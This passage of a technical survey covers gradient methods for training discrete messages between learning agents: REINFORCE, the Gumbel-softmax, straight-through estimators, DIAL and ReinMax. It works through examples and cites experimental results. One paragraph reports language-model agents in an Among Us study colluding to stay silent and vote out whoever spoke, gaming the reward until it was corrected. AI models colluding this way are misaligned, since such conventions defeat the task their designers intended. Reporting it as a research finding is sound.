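In the first test by Eccles and colleagues, each agent saw one handwritten digit. The sender transmitted one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. The researchers trained the two agents separately with REINFORCE, 50 times for each variant. Their second test, Treasure Hunt, was a maze in which one agent could find the treasure but only the other could reach it. The table shows the share of runs in which the agents learned to communicate usefully.

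| Added terms | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The terms help agents start communicating but don't ensure that their messages are useful. In a typical Treasure Hunt run with both terms, the sender only reported whether the treasure was in the rightmost of four tunnels. This is unsurprising, since messages about anything the sender sees can satisfy the signalling term, whether or not they help with the task. In Villanger and Bojesen's guessing game, discrete messages trained on the signalling term alone scored lower than those trained on the task reward alone (0.551 against 0.693, where 1 is the best possible).

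Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, but this didn't significantly improve results in either test. For a fixed receiver, the most influential message may be unrelated to what the sender sees. Rewarding *correct* influence makes more sense. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) did this with language models playing a version of Among Us, in which a group has to identify a hidden impostor. Each speaker earned a reward equal to the rise in the other players' belief that the real impostor was guilty, and a separate loss trained players to name the impostor from the discussion. Together, the reward and the loss doubled the win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, though most of the gain came from the loss.

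When Sarkar and colleagues let all the models in a group learn at once, the models sometimes agreed to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which worked until the impostor learned the convention. They fixed this by keeping one player's model frozen during training. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that share a team reward and lose a little reward for every symbol they send. Those agents need a separate penalty to stop them from never speaking.

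The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from Capone's experiment, in which the sender saw a few worked examples of a transformation of a coloured grid and the receiver had to apply the same transformation to a new grid. When training mixed all the transformations from the start, the sender transmitted nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved 2.3% of new three-step transformations. Adding the signalling term raised this to 15.0%. Starting with single-step transformations raised it to 15.8%, compared with 19.1% when gradients could pass through the symbols.

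Drawing more messages per input did not help, and neither did giving each symbol its own credit. Both should have helped if noisy estimates had been the main obstacle, so the main problem seems to be the ignored channel. However, a second set of 17 operations never produced the collapse, and none of the four explanations Capone tested could predict which sets would.

These senders also didn't have to learn vision from reward, because Capone trained that part of the network separately and froze it. When the sender had to learn vision from reward as well, the pair solved only 1.7% of the new transformations. That figure comes from two runs, but it suggests training as little of the network as possible with REINFORCE.

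### When the receiver supplies no gradient

If both agents are networks in the same program, there are usually easier options than learning from reward. One is the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing a symbol. Boldt and Mortensen call a game trained this way about as "vanilla" as any the field studies. Researchers still train agents from reward, though not only with REINFORCE. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) uses deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each choice, to train agents to use four symbols.

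REINFORCE is suitable when the program can observe what the receiver does but can't differentiate through it. The receiver might be a person, a commercial model that returns only text, or an agent that someone else trains. REINFORCE also works with all-or-nothing scores, which have no useful derivative. If backpropagation can train the receiver but can't reach the sender, Kharitonov and colleagues' EGG toolkit has a hybrid option that trains the receiver by backpropagation and only the sender by REINFORCE. In the number-guessing game, more than half of the hybrid runs succeeded, compared with about a fifth of the pure REINFORCE runs, but the pure runs also had to learn from an all-or-nothing loss.

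Rounds with a person are slow and expensive, so it helps to start from a language that already works. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) first taught their agents English colour names from about 12,400 rounds played by people, then used REINFORCE to adapt the naming to the game. Their receiver was a network, but the same order of training would suit a human receiver.

The sender's own reward must also depend on its message. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) gave one agent information that the other lacked and rewarded each for its own choice. Training messages by reward did no better than having no channel, as expected from the formula when the sender's reward is the same for every message. Their alternative trains each agent's messages so that the agent can reconstruct its own observation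 from everyone's messages combined. This method passes no gradients between agents and performed nearly as well as agents that shared all their observations.

Vector messages have no exact gradient in this situation either, but REINFORCE can still train them if the sender draws each number *m* from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The factor ∂ log *p*/∂μ is then (*m* − μ)/σ², so when a number above the mean earns more reward than the baseline, the update raises the mean. Variation in reward unrelated to the message enters the gradient estimate divided by σ, so reducing σ to make messages more precise also makes learning noisier.

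Villanger and Bojesen measured how much the gradient matters. In their guessing game, a sender that knew a three-letter code guided a receiver towards it over several turns. When the messages were vectors, the signalling term penalised any two in a batch that were too close together. Each reported score is the score of a run's best batch, averaged over 30 runs.

| What trains the messages | Continuous, gradients between agents | Continuous, no gradients between agents | Discrete, no gradients between agents |
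|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.693 |
| Signalling term | 0.958 | 0.803 | 0.551 |
| Both | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.782 |

When the agents were trained on the task reward alone, passing gradients between them made no difference to vector messages. The gradients helped most when the signalling term replaced REINFORCE. Villanger and Bojesen suspect that REINFORCE mostly added noise when the signalling term was present.

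Vectors still outperformed symbols when no gradients passed between agents, so they kept some of their advantage. One plausible reason is that nearby vectors tend to have similar effects on the receiver, so a reward for one vector is also evidence about its neighbours, whereas a reward for one symbol gives little information about other symbols. But the two versions also used different network designs and different forms of the signalling term, so the gap may not come entirely from the kind of message.

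## The Gumbel-softmax relaxation and its straight-through version

REINFORCE uses only a score from the receiver, even when the receiver is a neural network that backpropagation could pass through. The Gumbel-softmax lets the receiver's gradients reach the sender when the messages are symbols. It replaces the random choice of a symbol with a differentiable calculation whose output can be close to a one-hot vector.

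Two groups published the method independently in November 2016. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) gave it its usual name in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. In *The Concrete Distribution*, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) named it by combining the words "continuous" and "discrete".

### The Gumbel-max trick

The method starts from an unusual way of drawing a symbol, the Gumbel-max trick, which is decades older. Suppose the sender has given symbol *k* the probability *p*ₖ. The program then takes three steps:

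1. For every symbol in the vocabulary, it draws a number *u*ₖ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. It converts each number into *g*ₖ = −log(−log *u*ₖ). Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values such as record floods.
3. It adds *g*ₖ to log *p*ₖ and picks the symbol with the largest sum.

Symbol *k* wins with probability exactly *p*ₖ. To see why, define *T*ₖ = (−log *u*ₖ)/*p*ₖ. This equals *e* raised to minus the sum in step 3, so the symbol with the largest sum is the one with the smallest *T*ₖ. The quantity −log *u*ₖ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average, and dividing by *p*ₖ gives the waiting time for an event with rate *p*ₖ. The draw is therefore a race, and likelier symbols tend to finish sooner. The chance that symbol *j* has not finished by time *t* is *e*^(−*p*ⱼ*t*).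 For *k* to win at time *t*, it must finish then while all the others are still running:

$$P(k \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty p_k e^{-p_k t} \prod_{j \neq k} e^{-p_j t}\, dt = p_k \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, dt = p_k$$

The exponents combine into *e*^(−*t*) because the probabilities sum to 1.

Here is one draw from a vocabulary of three, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and random numbers 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3:

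| Symbol | *p* | *u* | *g* | log *p* + *g* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.087 | −0.606 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.500 | 0.296 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.186 | −1.795 | 6.02 |

Symbol 2 wins this draw, although symbol 1 was more likely beforehand.

The trick is useful because all the randomness is in the numbers *u*ₖ, which don't depend on the sender's weights. Once the program has drawn them, the message is a deterministic function of the sender's scores, and the only step without a useful derivative is the final argmax.

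### Softmax in place of argmax

The relaxation swaps that argmax for a softmax with a temperature τ, a positive number that the designer chooses:

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a list of positive numbers that sum to 1. The sender can use its raw scores (logits) in place of log *p*ₖ, since the two differ by a constant that cancels. The derivative of an entry with respect to its own logit is

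$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{y_k (1 - y_k)}{\tau}$$

For the draw above, the temperature has the following effect.

| Temperature | Message | Derivative of the winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.265, 0.654, 0.081) | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | (0.140, 0.847, 0.013) | 0.259 |
| 0.1 | (0.0001, 0.9999, 0.0000) | 0.001 |

As the temperature falls, the message gets closer to (0, 1, 0). The derivative first rises a little, because of the division by τ, and then drops sharply, because the factor 1 − *y*ₖ shrinks much faster than 1/τ grows. In the limit, the softmax becomes the argmax and the derivative is zero again.

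The largest entry is the same at every temperature, since dividing all the sums by the same number doesn't change their order. Maddison and colleagues state that rounding a relaxed sample to the nearest one-hot vector therefore gives each symbol with its correct probability, whatever the temperature.

A receiver usually converts each symbol into a learned vector, its embedding. The EGG toolkit by Kharitonov and colleagues applies the same conversion to a relaxed symbol, which gives an average of all the symbols' embeddings, weighted by the entries of *y*. At temperature 1, the receiver in the example would get 0.265 times the first embedding plus 0.654 times the second plus 0.081 times the third. If the message is a sequence, the sender's network also takes this average as input to produce the next symbol.

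### Bias, variance and vanishing gradients

At low temperatures, most draws give a derivative near zero, but a few give a much larger one. At temperature 0.1, for example, the derivative can reach 2.5 when the top two sums are nearly tied. A derivative of 0.001 from one draw therefore doesn't mean that the average gradient is small.

The earlier example of a sender that picks A or B with equal probability makes this precise. A earns one point more than B, and the true gradient is 0.25. With two symbols, the relaxed message has a single free entry, the weight *a* on A:

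$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \ell)/\tau}}$$

Here θ is the difference between the two logits and ℓ is the difference between the two Gumbel numbers, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If a blend of A and B earns their rewards blended in the same proportions, the gradient estimates are as follows.

| Temperature | Average estimate (true value 0.25) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
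| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |

At temperature 1, the gradient estimates vary little but are a third too small on average. At 0.1, the average is nearly right, but about two thirds of the draws give an estimate below 0.01, and the standard deviation is more than twice the true gradient. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces bias but increases variance.

In this game, REINFORCE with the best baseline gives exactly 0.25 on every draw, so the relaxation offers no advantage. It helps when messages are longer. In the earlier example with 17 symbols, the REINFORCE estimate for each symbol had a standard deviation of 1. The relaxed estimate for a symbol depends only on that symbol's own noise, because backpropagation returns a separate derivative for each symbol. At temperature 1, its standard deviation is still 0.07.

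Bias can build up, however, when one random choice affects the next. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports this in simulations that run over many time steps. At temperature 1, the gradient estimates varied little, but their average drifted further from the true gradient as the simulation went on. Long messages could plausibly have the same problem, since each symbol influences the next.

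Advice on choosing the temperature differs. Jang and colleagues usually start high and lower it during training to a small value above zero. In one experiment they stopped at 0.5, and in another they kept it at 1 throughout. Maddison and colleagues used fixed temperatures and did not find that lowering the temperature during training mattered. They recommend starting near 2/3, the best single value across their tests with two, four and eight symbols.

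### The leak between training and testing

A relaxed message contains more information than which symbol won. From (0.265, 0.654, 0.081), the receiver can also tell that symbol 1 came second and by how much. After training, the designer normally replaces the softmax with an argmax, which keeps only the winning symbol. Agents that have come to depend on the other entries then perform worse than they did in training.

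High temperatures make this dependence easy to learn. Suppose a sender has two symbols and the target weight on A is 0.7. The formula for *a* gives the required logit, and the last column shows the values of *a* when the noise is one standard deviation below or above zero.

| Temperature | Logit needed | Range of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | almost 0 to almost 1 |

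At temperature 10, the sender can outweigh the noise with large logits, so it can set the weight on A close to 0.7. It could use weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 as three different messages, even though the vocabulary has only two symbols. An argmax would turn all three into A. At temperature 0.1, the weight is below 0.01 or above 0.99 in about three quarters of draws, so the sender gains little by aiming for values in between.

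Maddison and colleagues warn that a relaxed symbol can communicate "much more than" the log₂ *n* bits that a choice among *n* symbols allows. They tested this with networks that predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half through layers of binary units. At high temperatures the units tended to take intermediate values, and the network did worse once the values became binary. In theory, they recommend a temperature of at most 1/(*n* − 1), which guarantees that the relaxed samples don't cluster around a blend of symbols. For a vocabulary of 10,000 that would be about 0.0001, which would leave almost no gradient. They say that much higher temperatures usually work in practice, because the samples become more sharply peaked as *n* grows.

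The leak also occurs in communication games. Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20% when they trained their agents with relaxed messages and then switched to discrete ones. They attribute the drop partly to real-valued messages letting the sender encode much more. They also note that their receiver reads a message one symbol at a time, so unfamiliar inputs can make its internal state evolve completely differently. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes the problem as frequent.

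Switching from relaxed symbols in training to one-hot vectors in testing doesn't always do much harm, though. Jang and colleagues made this switch with autoencoders, pairs of networks in which one compresses an image into a code and the other, the decoder, redraws the image from it. The code consisted of 20 symbols with ten options each. The version trained with relaxed symbols still had a lower test error than a version trained with one-hot vectors (101.5 against 107.8). Their decoder read all the symbols at once, and they lowered the temperature during training. Either difference from Havrylov and Titov's setup might explain why the switch did less harm.

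### The straight-through estimator

A straight-through estimator avoids the mismatch by sending a discrete value forward and using the gradient of a smooth substitute on the way back. In the Gumbel-softmax version, the program computes the relaxed sample *y*, rounds it to a one-hot vector *D*, and gives the receiver *D*. During backpropagation it acts as if the receiver had been given *y*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}$$

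In code, this is written as *D* + *y* − stop(*y*), where stop(·) returns its input unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when differentiating. The expression equals *D*, because *y* cancels, but its derivative is that of *y*.

In the three-symbol example, the receiver gets (0, 1, 0) at every temperature. The temperature affects only the backward pass, where the winning entry has a derivative of 0.226 at temperature 1 and 0.001 at temperature 0.1. A designer can therefore use a high temperature to get a useful gradient without passing extra information to the receiver. The agents also use the same kind of message in training and testing.

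The ordinary straight-through estimator is older and has no Gumbel noise in its backward pass. The program can draw a symbol by any method, and it uses the derivative of the probabilities *p* in place of the derivative of *y*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, trace the idea to the perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s and 1960s.

Both versions give biased gradient estimates. The true gradient depends on how the loss would change if the receiver got a different symbol. The estimator computes the slope of the loss at the symbol the sender used and, from that slope alone, extrapolates linearly to the other symbols. The estimate is therefore off if the loss changes nonlinearly between symbols.

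It can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the receiver can act on any weight *a* between 0 and 1, and the reward is *a*² − 1.5*a*. Then B (*a* = 0) earns 0 and A (*a* = 1) earns −0.5. The sender currently picks A 90% of the time and ought to use it less. The true gradient of the expected reward is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in reward, or 0.09 × (−0.5) = −0.045. But the slope of the reward is +0.5 at A and −1.5 at B. The ordinary straight-through estimator measures the slope at A in nine draws out of ten, so on average it returns

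$$0.09 \times \big(0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-1.5)\big) = +0.027$$

and training pushes the sender further towards the worse symbol.

Liu and colleagues proved that the ordinary estimator behaves this way in general. Its average is a first-order approximation to the true gradient, and is exact if the loss changes linearly from one symbol to another. The Gumbel-softmax version lacks that guarantee. In the example where A earned one point more than B, the reward was linear, so the ordinary estimator would return exactly 0.25, while the straight-through Gumbel-softmax would average 0.167 at temperature 1, the same as the relaxation. This extra bias helps explain why, in Liu and colleagues' experiments with autoencoders, the Gumbel-softmax version worked best at temperatures of 1 or below, where the bias is smaller, and the ordinary version at 1 or above.

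### Havrylov and Titov's image game

Havrylov and Titov ran the main early test of whether the bias does much damage in a real game. Their sender could use up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 to distinguish one photograph from 127 distractors. Both agents were recurrent networks, which write or read one symbol at a time. A network already trained on images had converted each photograph into a list of features, so the agents did not have to learn to extract these themselves. Training used more than 74,000 photographs, and testing used more than 40,000 others.

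Havrylov and Titov compared the straight-through Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE. The comparison seems reasonably fair to REINFORCE, which had a running-average baseline and a correction for the spread of the rewards. They also searched for REINFORCE's best learning rate, while for the straight-through agents they used a standard learning rate and searched for the best temperature.

REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method. Straight-through agents converged in fewer updates when they could write longer messages, even though longer messages allow far more possible codes. REINFORCE showed no clear trend with message length. This difference fits the example with 17 symbols, where only the REINFORCE estimates became noisier as the message got longer.

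The straight-through agents also communicated more successfully, except when messages were one symbol long, where REINFORCE did better. Havrylov and Titov speculate that the variance of REINFORCE is tolerable with such short messages, so its lack of bias matters more. Liu and colleagues later found a similar pattern outside communication, with unbiased methods doing better on problems with few discrete variables and large batches.

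Temperature mattered little in this game. The best fixed value was 1.2, slightly above the range that Liu and colleagues found best for the same estimator on autoencoders. Havrylov and Titov also tried a small network that set the temperature for each symbol, which improved success by 0.8% on average.

Their most interesting test concerned the bias itself. A biased direction can still reduce the loss if it makes an acute angle with the true gradient, so that a small enough step goes downhill. Nobody could compute the true gradient directly, because that would have meant trying every possible message. But its dot product with any chosen direction δ is just the rate at which the loss changes along δ, and the program can measure that by moving all the weights *w* slightly forwards and backwards:

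$$\delta \cdot \nabla J(w) \approx \frac{J(w + \epsilon \delta) - J(w - \epsilon \delta)}{2\epsilon}$$

*J* is the expected loss and ε is a small number. After 400 updates, over 99% of the straight-through directions made an acute angle with the true gradient. Methods with this property converge to a point where the true gradient is zero if the step sizes meet certain conditions.

An acute angle is a weak requirement, since a direction at 89 degrees to the gradient meets it but would make very slow progress. The test also does not show that wrong-way updates like the one in the example are rare in other games. Still, the test and the high success rates together are good evidence that the bias was harmless here. *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020), which builds on the same estimator, attributes much of Havrylov and Titov's success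 to that estimator.

The agents' language had some structure. In messages of up to five symbols, symbol 5747 in first place appeared with pictures of animals, and following it with 5747 and 7125 narrowed the pictures to a particular kind of bear. The same symbol in third place had no clear meaning, so its meaning depended on position. These observations come from a small sample of messages, which Havrylov and Titov chose by starting from random photographs.

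The sender also had several ways of describing the same picture, which Havrylov and Titov compare to paraphrase, and this variety grew with message length. Individual symbols seemed to matter less than English words do. Deleting the most important symbol from a message lowered the receiver's probability for the right picture by 0.193 on average, while deleting the most important word from a human caption lowered it by 0.287 for a receiver trained on captions.

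Because gradients could reach the sender, adding a second objective was easy. In one version, Havrylov and Titov penalised messages to which a language model trained on English captions assigned low probability. Success fell from 95.7% to 52.5%, the same as for the receiver trained on human captions. The penalty made the messages statistically more like English but did nothing to make the agents use "red" for red things. To tie words to their English meanings, they trained the sender to write captions while it played the game. Its captions were no better or worse than those of a sender that never played.

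### How temperature affects the information sent

Havrylov and Titov's agents received discrete messages throughout, so temperature could affect only their gradients. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov and colleagues gave the receiver the relaxed sample itself during training, so temperature also determined how close the messages were to real symbols. After training, the sender always transmitted its top-scoring symbol.

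These agents tended to send little more than the minimum information the task required, and temperature affected how close they came to that minimum. In the number-guessing game, Kharitonov and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, and lower ones consistently led to messages with lower entropy. The same happened with pairs of handwritten digits at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The final messages in both games were fully discrete, so the training temperature had a lasting effect on the code the agents learned.

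A plausible reason is that noise makes fine distinctions harder to communicate. At low temperatures, the sender can't keep two messages apart by mixing symbols in slightly different proportions. Each distinction needs its own reliable symbol, and the receiver has to learn a response to each one. At higher temperatures, the sender can easily encode distinctions that the task doesn't need, and some of them remain as separate symbols when the argmax replaces the relaxed sample.

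Kharitonov and colleagues followed the entropy during training in a few individual runs. When it started above the minimum for the task, it generally fell towards that minimum, sometimes while accuracy was still rising, so the agents had not simply failed to discover richer codes. When it started below the minimum, it rose. The researchers think the entropy falls because it is hard to keep two agents coordinated on many messages.

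This can be reconciled with the paraphrases in Havrylov and Titov's game, because a sender that samples its symbols can word the same content in several ways, whereas one that always takes its top-scoring symbol has a single message for each input. Kharitonov and colleagues also found that message entropy stayed further above the minimum when they allowed sequences of symbols, although they trained those agents with the hybrid of REINFORCE and backpropagation.

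In the test described earlier, every label was random. Kharitonov and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which only half of the training labels were wrong. At first every system learned the true labels and reached about 97% accuracy on clean test images. With more training, the agents at temperature 10 and those with continuous channels began to memorise the wrong labels and their test accuracy fell, while accuracy at temperature 1 stayed high.

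To check that the channel was responsible, they went back to fully random labels and added an extra layer to the network, either in the sender just before the channel or in the receiver just after it. The layer should help memorisation equally in either place if plenty of information can cross the channel, but less in the receiver if little can, because the receiver would lack the details it needs. As predicted, the layer's position made a bigger difference at low temperature.

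Training at low temperatures also made the agents more robust to small image changes in the direction that most increased the error. Accuracy fell least for agents trained at a temperature of 0.1.

A low temperature is not the right choice for every purpose. A designer who wants a robust classifier may welcome a code that omits everything unnecessary. But agents will develop very little language on an easy task, and Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants a rich language has to set varied problems that require one.

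The Gumbel-softmax was also the most practical of the methods they tried. As with the hybrid, more than half of its runs succeeded in the number game. With the digit images, where the networks were more complex, it was the only method that worked consistently, succeeding in about 80% of runs.

### Newer estimators

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the bias of straight-through gradients while keeping their variance low. The best-known method is ReinMax, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2023. The ordinary straight-through estimator uses the slope at one symbol to predict the effect of switching to another. ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at both symbols. This is the trapezoidal rule for estimating the area under a curve, and it is exact when the loss is a quadratic function of the message. In the example with reward *a*² − 1.5*a*, the average slope is (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5, and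 the estimate equals the true gradient, −0.045.

ReinMax doesn't have to run the receiver twice to get both slopes. Over many rounds the sender draws every symbol, so ReinMax can compute the slope only at the drawn symbol and reweight it so that the average over draws matches the estimate from both slopes. This adds negligible computation.

Autoencoders for handwritten digits had an average training error of 103.2 over six configurations when trained with ReinMax, compared with 105.2 with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 116.7 with the ordinary straight-through estimator. In a model small enough for Liu and colleagues to compute the true gradient exactly, ReinMax's gradients were also closer to it in direction.

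ReinMax has lower bias than the ordinary straight-through estimator but higher variance. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for its gradient estimates in a small autoencoder, against 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They reduced the variance with an idea from the earlier Gumbel-Rao method. Many sets of Gumbel numbers produce the same symbol, so the program can keep the symbol fixed, redraw noise consistent with it several times, and average the resulting derivatives. Methods that do this run about three times slower.

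One of Wang and Bui's two new estimators did best on the two configurations that they say had the most options per symbol. With 64 options per symbol, its test error was 102.8, compared with 103.4 for ReinMax and 106.0 for the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. They conclude that low variance matters more as problems grow. If the trend continues, this would favour their approach in games with large vocabularies, although a vocabulary of 10,000 is much larger than 64.

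He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that, for common discrete variables, no estimator that multiplies the receiver's slope by a weight can be exact for every smooth loss. The realistic goal is to be exact for simple losses, such as linear or quadratic ones. They give a general recipe for polynomials of any chosen degree and pick the weights with the least variance, but higher degrees can bring much higher variance. They also note that an earlier second-order estimator with lower theoretical variance than ReinMax did not consistently beat it in practice. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) instead replaces the Gumbel-softmax with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators.

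Liu and colleagues, Wang and Bui, and He and Wu tested their estimators on tasks such as autoencoders, parsing and topic models, but not on communication games. The autoencoder results probably carry over in part, since an encoder that compresses an image into symbols for a decoder is much like a sender describing it to a receiver. But an autoencoder produces all its symbols at once from a small set of options, while Havrylov and Titov's sender chose each symbol based on the previous ones. A lower loss also does not show whether the resulting code would be more compositional or easier to read. ReinMax would be easy to try in a referential game, because it needs only a few more lines of code than the ordinary straight-through estimator.

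The Gumbel-softmax is still the usual choice for training discrete messages by backpropagation. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) describes it as the field's default but argues that one-hot vectors limit how much information each symbol can carry, and that sampling symbols at random makes training slower and less accurate. ReinMax and the variants by Wang and Bui also use one-hot vectors and random sampling, so better gradients alone won't answer these objections.

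## Binary messages trained with noise and straight-through gradients

A sender that picks one symbol out of 10,000 with a softmax needs 10,000 scores. If it writes the symbol's number in binary, it needs only 14 outputs, one for each bit. Each output is a real number *x*, the signal, and the bit is 1 if *x* is above zero and 0 otherwise. This threshold function, H(*x*), is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so it blocks the gradient as argmax does.

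Foerster and colleagues trained agents to send binary messages some months before the Gumbel-softmax appeared. Their method, DIAL, passes gradients between agents and relies on a component called the discretise/regularise unit (DRU).

### How noise makes messages nearly binary

During training, the unit adds random noise *n* to the signal and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

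$$m = \operatorname{sig}(x + n), \qquad \operatorname{sig}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After training, the unit drops the noise and applies the threshold, so *m* = H(*x*).

The sigmoid is smooth, so gradients can pass from the receiver to the sender. But without noise the sender could encode extra information in intermediate values, as it can with relaxed symbols at high temperatures. The table shows how noise with σ = 2 discourages this. The middle column gives the message when the noise is one standard deviation below or above zero.

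| Signal | Range of the message | Chance that noise pushes it below ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.92 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.98 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.98 to almost 1 | 0.1% |

If the receiver should act differently on two inputs, it makes mistakes whenever the noise mixes up their signals. The sender can reduce these mistakes by raising one signal and lowering the other. Training therefore pushes the signals away from zero until the sigmoid is so flat that the noise hardly changes the message, which is then close to 0 or 1. The push weakens as the signals move away from zero, because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at zero to about 0.002 at 6.

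Foerster and colleagues found that agents trained without noise sent values clustered around the middle of the range, while agents trained with noise sent values in two separate groups. They also found that the noise was essential for good results.

### Learning from reward compared with learning from gradients

Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) with RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning). RIAL treats a message as one more action and trains it from reward by deep Q-learning. DIAL trains actions the same way but trains messages with gradients from the receiver. They tested each method both with one network shared by all agents and with a separate network for each agent.

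One task was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. That prisoner can announce that everyone has been there. The team earns 1 if this is true and −1 if it is false. With three prisoners, all four versions found an optimal strategy within 5,000 rounds, and DIAL with a shared network was the fastest. In DIAL's solution, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

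With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared network, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Sharing a network therefore seems to have mattered about as much as passing gradients.

The gap was wider in two games with images of handwritten digits. In one, each of two agents saw a red or green digit and could send a single bit, either about its colour or about whether it was odd or even. The odd-or-even bit was worth more. RIAL fluctuated around poor solutions, while DIAL scored much higher. In the other game, the agents exchanged one bit at each of four steps and then had to name each other's digit. DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, but RIAL's failed to learn the task.

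A simpler game shows why learning from reward stalls. The sender sees a bit *s*₁, the receiver sees another bit *s*₂ and takes an action *a*, which is 1 or 2, and the reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a}$$

Until the receiver responds to messages, both messages earn 1 and −1 equally often. Their average reward is zero, so Q-learning does not train the sender to favor either one.

The gradient does not average out in this way. Suppose, for example, that the receiver's network happens to start with a slight sensitivity to the message, and predicts a reward of *Q* = *cm*(−1)^(*s*₂+*a*), where *c* is a small positive number. The receiver learns by reducing the squared error (*Q* − *r*)². While *Q* is still close to zero, the derivative of that error with respect to the message is

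$$2(Q - r)\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m} \approx -2r\,c\,(-1)^{s_2 + a} = -2c\,(-1)^{s_1}$$

The terms in *s*₂ and *a* appear twice and cancel. The result depends only on the sender's own bit, so training pushes the message up whenever *s*₁ is 0 and down whenever it is 1. The sender learns to report its bit even though its average reward is still zero.

Foerster and colleagues also used the four-step digit game to test how much noise the channel needs. They estimated that with σ above 2 a receiver can reliably tell only two values apart, which limits the channel to one bit. Less noise was enough when the agents had no reason to send extra information. With σ = 0.5 and four bits, which are enough for ten digits, performance after the switch to real bits was at least as good as in training. When the agents could send only one bit, performance fell to about 0.7 of its training level because they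 had been encoding extra information in intermediate values, which the threshold removed.

RIAL is a weak stand-in for learning from reward in general, because it lacked the terms that Eccles and colleagues later added to make reward-trained agents signal and listen. The tasks were also small, though they were hard to learn in 2016. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for training teams of agents, includes the prisoners' riddle as a "debugging tool". *SCALE-COMM* (2026) describes RIAL and DIAL as effective in small cooperative settings but poor at scaling to dynamic or high-dimensional ones.

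### Five ways to train a bit

By the early 2020s, researchers had several methods for training discrete messages with gradients, but had mostly tested each on different tasks and with different learning algorithms. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them in the same DIAL-style system, including the straight-through noise unit (ST-DRU), which it introduced.

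The methods differ in what the receiver gets during and after training, and in which function backpropagation differentiates. For a single bit, the Gumbel-softmax simplifies to a sigmoid with noise, which makes it easy to compare with the noise unit. In the table, *n* is Gaussian noise, ℓ is the difference between two Gumbel samples, and τ is the temperature.

| Method | Message in training | Function differentiated | Message in use |
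|---|---|---|---|
| Plain straight-through | H(*x*) | *x* | H(*x*) |
| Noise unit | sig(*x* + *n*) | sig(*x* + *n*) | H(*x*) |
| Gumbel-softmax | sig((*x* + ℓ)/τ) | sig((*x* + ℓ)/τ) | H(*x* + ℓ) |
| Straight-through noise unit | H(*x* + *n*) | sig(*x* + *n*) | H(*x*) |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | H(*x* + ℓ) | sig((*x* + ℓ)/τ) | H(*x* + ℓ) |

Plain straight-through estimation always uses a derivative of 1. The straight-through noise unit adds noise before the threshold and uses the slope of the noisy sigmoid as the derivative.

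At temperature 1, the noise unit and the Gumbel-softmax are almost the same during training, differing only in the kind of noise. The Gumbel-softmax's noise, ℓ, has a standard deviation of about 1.8, close to the 2 that Foerster and colleagues used. The important difference is that after training, this version of the Gumbel-softmax still adds noise and the noise unit does not.

### The results

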